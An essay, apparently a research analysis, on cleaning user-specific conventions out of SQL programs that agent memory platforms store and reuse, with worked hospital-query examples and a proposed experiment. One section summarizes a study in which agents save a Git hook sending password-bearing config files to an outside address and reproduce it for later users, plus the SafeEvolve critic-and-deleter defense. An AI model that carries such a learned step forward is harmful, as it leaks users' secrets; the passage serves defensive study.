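3. Procedural conventions shape the whole program, including the order in which it joins tables, its intermediate steps and its control flow.
4. A code sanitizer could therefore remove semantic and transformation conventions, but not procedural ones.

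They call a convention localized if it sits in one place and pervasive if it shapes the whole program.

### Which conventions are pervasive

The hospital's query doesn't fit this argument. Yang and colleagues classify counting each patient once as procedural, but the stored query does this with a single word, `DISTINCT`. Deleting it from `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)` gives the number of uses instead of patients, as long as every row has a patient number.

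Their other procedural conventions are similar. Of the seven they wrote for the two clinical databases, four count unique patients, drugs or days, two loosen the matching of drug names, and one takes an absolute value. A programmer could implement each by changing one expression. Most also meet Yang and colleagues' definition of a transformation convention, which includes removing duplicates and normalizing data.

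Some of their semantic conventions need larger changes. For the user who wanted microbiology cultures to count as lab tests, the agent saved a program that queries two tables. An editor would have to remove one of the queries and the code that merges the results. Another user wanted only prescriptions issued during intensive care, which probably requires another table to determine when each patient was there.

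"Procedural" does not mean "pervasive". How far a convention spreads depends on the program, and the same rule can be one word in one program and several steps in another. A convention could be pervasive. For example, if an analyst asks the agent to treat readmissions within 30 days as a single hospital stay, the program has to merge admissions into stays first, and every later count and average uses the merged stays. But that rule changes what "stay" means, which would make it semantic rather than procedural in Yang and colleagues' scheme.

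Some features of a program's structure don't affect its answer. For example, reordering inner joins, which keep only matching rows, leaves the result unchanged. A habit of joining tables in a certain order could therefore slow a colleague's query but wouldn't make it wrong.

Yang and colleagues support their prediction with the small drop in procedural contamination. But the sanitizer they measured left the code unchanged, so it would have missed any convention in the code, whether it was one word or spread over fifty lines. They also say the rate of procedural contamination is lower in unfiltered clinical stores because a single record is less likely to capture a whole workflow. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that such conventions shape the whole stored program.

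### The respiration case

The main example of a procedural convention surviving the text sanitizer contains an ordinary bug. A user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between the first and last readings of the latest intensive care stay, and wanted only the size of the change. The right answer is the absolute value of the last reading minus the first, but the agent's program subtracted the lowest reading from the highest.

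The sanitizer deleted the request for an absolute value and left the program alone. A later user asked for the ordinary signed change and got 26 instead of −1. But the absolute value of −1 is 1, so 26 would have been wrong even for someone who shared the source user's convention. Two sets of invented readings show how the bug could go unnoticed:

| Readings in order | Last minus first | Absolute value | Highest minus lowest |
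|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 40, 14, 17 | −1 | 1 | 26 |
| 14, 16, 19 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The program gives the source user the right answer only when the first and last readings are also the extremes. A correctness check could have caught this fault before the platform saved the program, without any information about later users, if the test data had included readings like those in the first row.

The editor also can't fix this bug by deleting code. The program computes a range, and someone has to write new code that uses the order of the readings to get the change over time. Deletion would have worked if the agent had written `abs(last - first)`, because removing `abs` would have restored the signed change.

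Yang and colleagues describe one other sanitizer failure in detail, the loose matching of drug names, and it may involve a second bug. They report that the inherited pattern matched fewer drug records, but a looser pattern should match at least as many as an exact one. They don't print the code, so the cause is uncertain, but neither example cleanly tests whether an editor could remove a correctly written convention.

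### Deleting the clause

The most direct repair to the procedure query is the one-word deletion:

```
before:  ORDER BY COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) DESC
after:   ORDER BY COUNT(subject_id) DESC
```

The colleague now gets the right ranking, but the editor needs the first analyst's original request to make this edit safely. The code alone doesn't show whether `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)` is a convention, as in a query for the top three procedures, or a requirement, as in a query for the number of patients who had a breathing tube. The text sanitizer deletes the sentence that identifies the convention, so the platform should edit the code before it cleans the text, or do both together.

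Deleting a `DISTINCT` that a query needs can make its count wrong. Suppose a query joins each procedure to the patient's diagnoses. If a patient has four diagnoses, one procedure produces four rows, and counting distinct procedure numbers ensures it is counted only once. An editor that removed the `DISTINCT` because it mistook it for somebody's preference would cause the query to count that procedure four times.

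A deeper difference between editing text and editing code is that a written question can leave open how to count repeated procedures, while a query must use some method to run. Deleting a sentence from the question may only leave the method unspecified, but deleting `DISTINCT` makes the query count the repeats. The next analyst preparing a utilization review no longer has the query that gave the right answer, and may get the wrong ranking without any warning.

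### Adding a parameter

The editor can keep both ways of counting by turning the convention into a parameter with a stated default:

```
-- count_by: 'uses' (default) or 'patients'
SELECT proc FROM procedures_icd
GROUP BY proc
ORDER BY CASE WHEN :count_by = 'patients'
              THEN COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)
              ELSE COUNT(*) END DESC
LIMIT 3
```

This keeps the query almost as reusable, since both analysts can run it. It requires more knowledge than deletion, because the editor has to identify the convention, work out the alternative and choose a default. Choosing the default is the risky step, because an editor who wants the revised query to behave as it did before will choose `'patients'`, and the colleague will still get the same wrong ranking. It would be safer to use a definition that the data team has agreed on as the default.

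A default lets an overnight report run with nobody there to answer questions, which a parameter with no default would not. But the agent may keep the default without considering whether it suits the request, which removes much of the benefit of exposing the choice.

Parameters also need testing. The first analyst accepted results only from the `'patients'` branch. A program with ten conventions and two options for each has 1,024 combinations, and the source user has checked one. Adding a parameter also doesn't fix a bug. The respiration program could offer a choice between signed and unsigned changes and still return a range instead of a change.

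### Regenerating the code

Yang and colleagues suggest a more drastic approach, which is to store a cleaned description and have the agent write fresh code from it. They didn't test this. For the hospital, the stored description might be:

```
task:       rank procedures by frequency and return the top three
data:       procedures_icd has one row per procedure performed;
            proc names the procedure, subject_id the patient
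undecided:  how to count repeats on the same patient
```

The agent writes `COUNT(*)` if the colleague says that every use should count, and `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)` if the next analyst wants patients counted. The platform doesn't have to find the convention in the old program, so this approach also works for conventions that really are spread throughout the code. The approach would also have discarded the respiration bug along with the old program.

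Someone still has to know what to leave out of the description. A careless summary of the stored query could easily include "rank procedures by number of patients", and new code written from it would reproduce the convention. Leaving out the "undecided" line would also be a mistake, because nothing would remind the agent that it has a choice to make.

The obvious drawback is the loss of working code. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points to another, which is that large collections of free-form text go stale, contradict themselves and are hard to validate. This is partly why the system it describes stores experience as executable code. A platform can check a stored program by running it against a test, which it can't do with text.

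### Displaying the assumption

The platform can also leave the query as it is and put its assumption where the later agent will read it:

```
-- Assumption: counts each patient once per procedure.
-- Reason: one analyst's utilization review.
-- To count every use, replace COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) with COUNT(*).
```

Adding a comment to the code requires the same knowledge of the convention as deletion does, but an error does less harm because a mistaken comment leaves the code intact. Commenting also preserves all of the stored work. However, it works only if the later agent notices the comment and acts on it, and GPT-4o usually went wrong even when it could read the source user's instruction.

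General statements of scope don't seem to be enough. The displayed text has to state the choice that changes the answer. The skills in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* had text on when to use them, yet most of the failures involved skills that looked relevant. In 86 of the 125 confirmed functional failures, a skill led Claude Opus 4.6 to omit or get wrong a required part of the task, such as a calculation, an output format or a domain rule. The description "use for procedure rankings" would be accurate for the hospital's query but wouldn't help the colleague.

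An agent can run a script without reading it, so the assumption would have to appear in the skill's instructions or in the result the script returns.

The next table compares the methods for three later users of the procedure query. Two of them type the same question but want different counts.

| Stored item | Wants uses, doesn't say | Asks for patients | Wants patients, doesn't say |
|---|---|---|---|
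| Original query, copied | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Query with the clause deleted | Right | Right if the agent restores the rule | Wrong |
| Parameter with default "uses" | Right | Right if the agent sets it | Wrong |
| Description with the choice marked undecided | Right if the agent asks | Right if the new code works | Right if the agent asks |
| Original query with its assumption displayed | Right if the agent asks | Right | Right if the agent asks |

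Deletion and a silent default change which users get the wrong answer. This helps if most people want uses counted, but the query still isn't safe for everyone. The best choice for this query is probably a parameter, with its meaning displayed and an instruction to ask the user whenever the request doesn't make the intended meaning clear. The default would then apply only when there is nobody to ask.

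### SafeEvolve

The closest tested method edits skills to remove unsafe steps. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study agents that turn completed tasks into skills and sometimes save a harmful step along with a useful procedure. In one example, a user asks for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone works with a code repository. The requested hook sends local configuration files, which may contain passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure as the standard convention. When someone later asks for the standard hooks in a new copy of a project, the agent writes one that sends out the files again.

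The benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternate with blocks of three harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after each block. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session that keeps only the skill library. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of the combinations caused harm in the new session.

Their defense, SafeEvolve, from August 2026, works in several steps:

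1. A model called the critic reads each proposed skill and its history. It returns a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages.
2. Another model, the deleter, removes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add safeguards or any other new instructions.
3. The critic scores the result. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and its risk is lower. After two failed attempts, the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.
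4. When an agent looks for skills later, the system ranks them by estimated usefulness minus risk. It retires a skill after two harmful uses, or sooner if the risk score is high.

A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, adds a replay test before accepting an edited skill. It reruns a small set of harmless tasks and checks that the agent completes about as many as before, or more. If the edit fails, the system quarantines the original skill reversibly. The variant also tells the deleter to preserve the useful workflow, and it lowers a risky skill's rank before retiring it.

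Mao and colleagues tested these defenses on the OpenClaw agent with two learning methods, so each row below covers 150 runs in the new session.

| Defense | Runs with harm | Runs that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| Control using only usefulness | 8.0% | 30.7% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve without the deleter | 7.3% | 8.0% | 44.7% |
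| SafeEvolve without retirement | 5.3% | 17.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 11.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut the number of harmful runs from 32 to 6, but the agent completed 19 fewer tasks. SafeEvolve-UP made up most of that drop, with 8 harmful runs. Because SafeEvolve-UP changes several things at once, the results don't show how much of the recovery came from the replay test.

The results are also weaker evidence for editing than the headline figures suggest. Much of the reduction in harm appeared in the control, which drops skills that don't seem useful without reading them. Removing the deleter raised the number of harmful runs from 6 to 11. The increase came entirely from one learning method, where harmful runs rose from 5 to 11, while under the other they fell from 1 to 0. Mao and colleagues examined only 32 edited skills for the effect on risk, and the critic that had marked the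 passages also scored the edits. Retirement seems to have prevented more useful work than editing did, since completion was 20 points higher without retirement.

### Why a local rule is harder to remove

SafeEvolve's critic would approve the procedure query. It is instructed to pass ordinary useful procedures and to look for dangers such as mishandled passwords, irreversible actions and data sent to untrusted addresses, and a counting rule is none of these. Rewriting the instructions to cover local conventions would be easy, but several of the design's assumptions would no longer hold.

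Deleting a step that leaks passwords takes nothing from legitimate users, but deleting the counting rule does. To see what this means for a replay test, let $p$ be the share of later users who want patients counted. The original query is right for a share $p$ of them, and the edited query for a share $1-p$. The change in the share of correct answers is

$$\Delta U = (1-p) - p = 1 - 2p.$$

If the replayed tasks reflect what later users want, the test accepts the edit when fewer than half of those users want patients counted. With $p$ at 30%, the edit raises correct answers from 30% to 70%, but the other 30% of users now get a wrong ranking where the original query would have given them the right one. The test rejects the edit if the replay set contains only the first analyst's request, and accepts it if the set contains only the colleague's.

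SafeEvolve also learns from harm that a judge can detect in the agent's actions. In the benchmark, the judge is a model that checks the agent's log for harmful actions. Such a judge would find no evidence against the query in the log of the colleague's session.

The part of SafeEvolve that carries over best is narrowing, in which the deleter may limit an unconditional rule to the task it came from. In a written skill, "count each patient once" could become "for utilization reviews, count each patient once", which keeps the rule for those who need it. SQL cannot be narrowed with such a small change in wording. The editor would have to add a parameter or a condition, and SafeEvolve's deleter is not allowed to add new content.

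### What regeneration would lose

Several experiments have tested how well an agent works from a description alone, but none measured contamination. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent memories from other kinds of programming task in four forms. A trajectory contains the commands from an earlier attempt and their output. A workflow keeps only the useful actions. A summary describes what happened and why, and an insight states a general lesson without mentioning particular files.

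Given three attempts at each task, the agent with GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with trajectories, 53.8% with workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with insights. More abstract memories did better, although the gaps are small. Kim and colleagues then compared insights with each other to check that the format wasn't responsible. On three of the benchmarks, the agent solved 53.4% of tasks with the most general insights and 52.3% with the most specific ones.

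Concrete memories can mislead an agent. In one case, an agent hit an error because it followed commands from an old trajectory that suited a different task. Kim and colleagues call this brittle implementation anchoring. They also report that most of the benefit from insights came from general working habits, such as inspecting the files first and testing a change before submitting it. Only 5.5% came from transferring an algorithm or similar strategy.

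These results support regeneration only up to a point, because the memories came from other kinds of work. When two hospital analysts use the same database, the next agent needs concrete details such as the name of the right table. In Shi and colleagues' tests on one hospital database, memory of correct solutions raised accuracy by about 12 points on questions of medium difficulty, and by about 6 on the easiest and the hardest. Regeneration could lose some of that gain, though probably not all of it. Removing background knowledge about where to find the data had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 58.97% to 33.66%, but a cleaned description can include that knowledge.

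*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hospital's situation. Its agent fixed bugs in software projects and could draw on 300 solved cases, and the most relevant case always came from the same project. *REM* turned each case into a structured description of about 270 tokens covering where the bug was, what caused it, how to fix it and how to check the fix, and kept the old code edits separately.

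| What Claude Sonnet 4.5 received | Bugs fixed, of 99 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 24.9% |
| Full log of the related case | 24.2% |
| Prose summary of the related case | 23.2% |
| Structured description | 26.9% |
| Description, plus old edits from the first change to the code | 25.3% |
| Description, plus old edits shown once after a failed test | 27.6% |

Adding the old edits helped by less than one point at best and did harm when the agent saw them too early. This is encouraging for regeneration, because a good description accounted for nearly all of the improvement. But no difference was statistically significant, not even the one between the best result and no memory, and the log and summary rows come from single runs. The memory had a clearer effect on costs, which it reduced by 17%.

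In single runs with other models, the two strongest did 2.0 to 9.1 points worse with every form of memory tested. Discarding the stored code might therefore not hurt a strong model's performance on a familiar kind of task. But a description could cause harm at the hospital, because descriptions in Chen and colleagues' format include the approach that worked last time. A description of the procedure query would probably say that it counts unique patients, so the platform would have to clean it before using it for the colleague.

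A system could also rewrite memories when an agent retrieves them, but the one relevant test is discouraging. When Kim and colleagues had a model adapt each retrieved insight to the new task, the agent solved 60.8% of tasks on three benchmarks, compared with 63.0% when the insights were unchanged. They suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need later.

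### An experiment to decide between the methods

A decisive test could begin with Yang and colleagues' 25 clinical conventions and put the same stored work into each of these stores:

- a store without the source user's record
- the raw record
- the record after text-level sanitization
- the source question and solution without the convention, to measure the value of an ordinary example
- four cleaned versions of the record, one for each method

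The simplest way to test regeneration is to delete the solution field from each cleaned record and make the agent write its own solution. Everything else should stay the same, as in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, which compared runs on identical tasks and changed only the available skill. One set of runs should use GPT-4o, for comparison with the original results, and another should use a current model.

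Before any of this, the researchers should check that each source program is correct for its source user, so that they don't mistake bugs like the one in the respiration program for conventions. They should add conventions that no user stated, and some that actually appear throughout a program. They should also include tasks that the agent sometimes fails without memory, because otherwise regenerating code will seem to have no downside.

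Each convention needs to be tested with the three kinds of later user in the comparison table above. A simulated user can know the intended meaning and reveal it only if the agent asks. If the test left out users who want the stored convention, deleting it would look better than it is.

The main measure is the share of wrong answers for each kind of user, with plausible wrong answers counted separately from crashes. The researchers should also record questions to the user, computing resources used, how many records each method discards, and how often an edit breaks a correct program. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) offers a useful model for measuring lost reuse. It tests defenses against deliberate attacks on EHRAgent's shared memory and counts how many memories each defense withholds from harmless questions. Complete isolation withheld 71.4%. SAFE-Mem's own defense, which blocks a database call if the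 patient number comes only from another user's records, withheld 2.0%.

There are too few existing conventions for a firm comparison. A simple comparison would need about 75 independent pairs per method, each made up of a convention and a later task, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in contamination from 41% to 20% at the 5% significance level. Testing 25 conventions on three tasks each would give 75 pairs, but pairs that share a convention are not independent. Adding new conventions would provide more information than repeating runs.

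| Method | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Deleting the clause | Errors fall for users who want the default but rise as much for users who want the convention, or edits often break correct programs |
| Parameter with a default | Agents leave the default in place when the request calls for the other value, or the new branch often fails |
| Regeneration | On tasks the agent sometimes fails, accuracy is no better than with an empty record, or fresh code repeats the convention |
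| Displayed assumption | Contamination stays close to the rate for raw records |

The same data could test the prediction about pervasive conventions. Before the runs, a programmer who doesn't know how Yang and colleagues classified each convention would record the smallest edit that removes it from the stored program. If deletion fails more often for conventions that need larger edits, regardless of type, then the difficulty depends on how widely a convention is spread through the program. If procedural conventions are still hard to delete when the edit is a single word, Yang and colleagues would be right that they are harder to clean, but the reason couldn't be that they shape the whole program.
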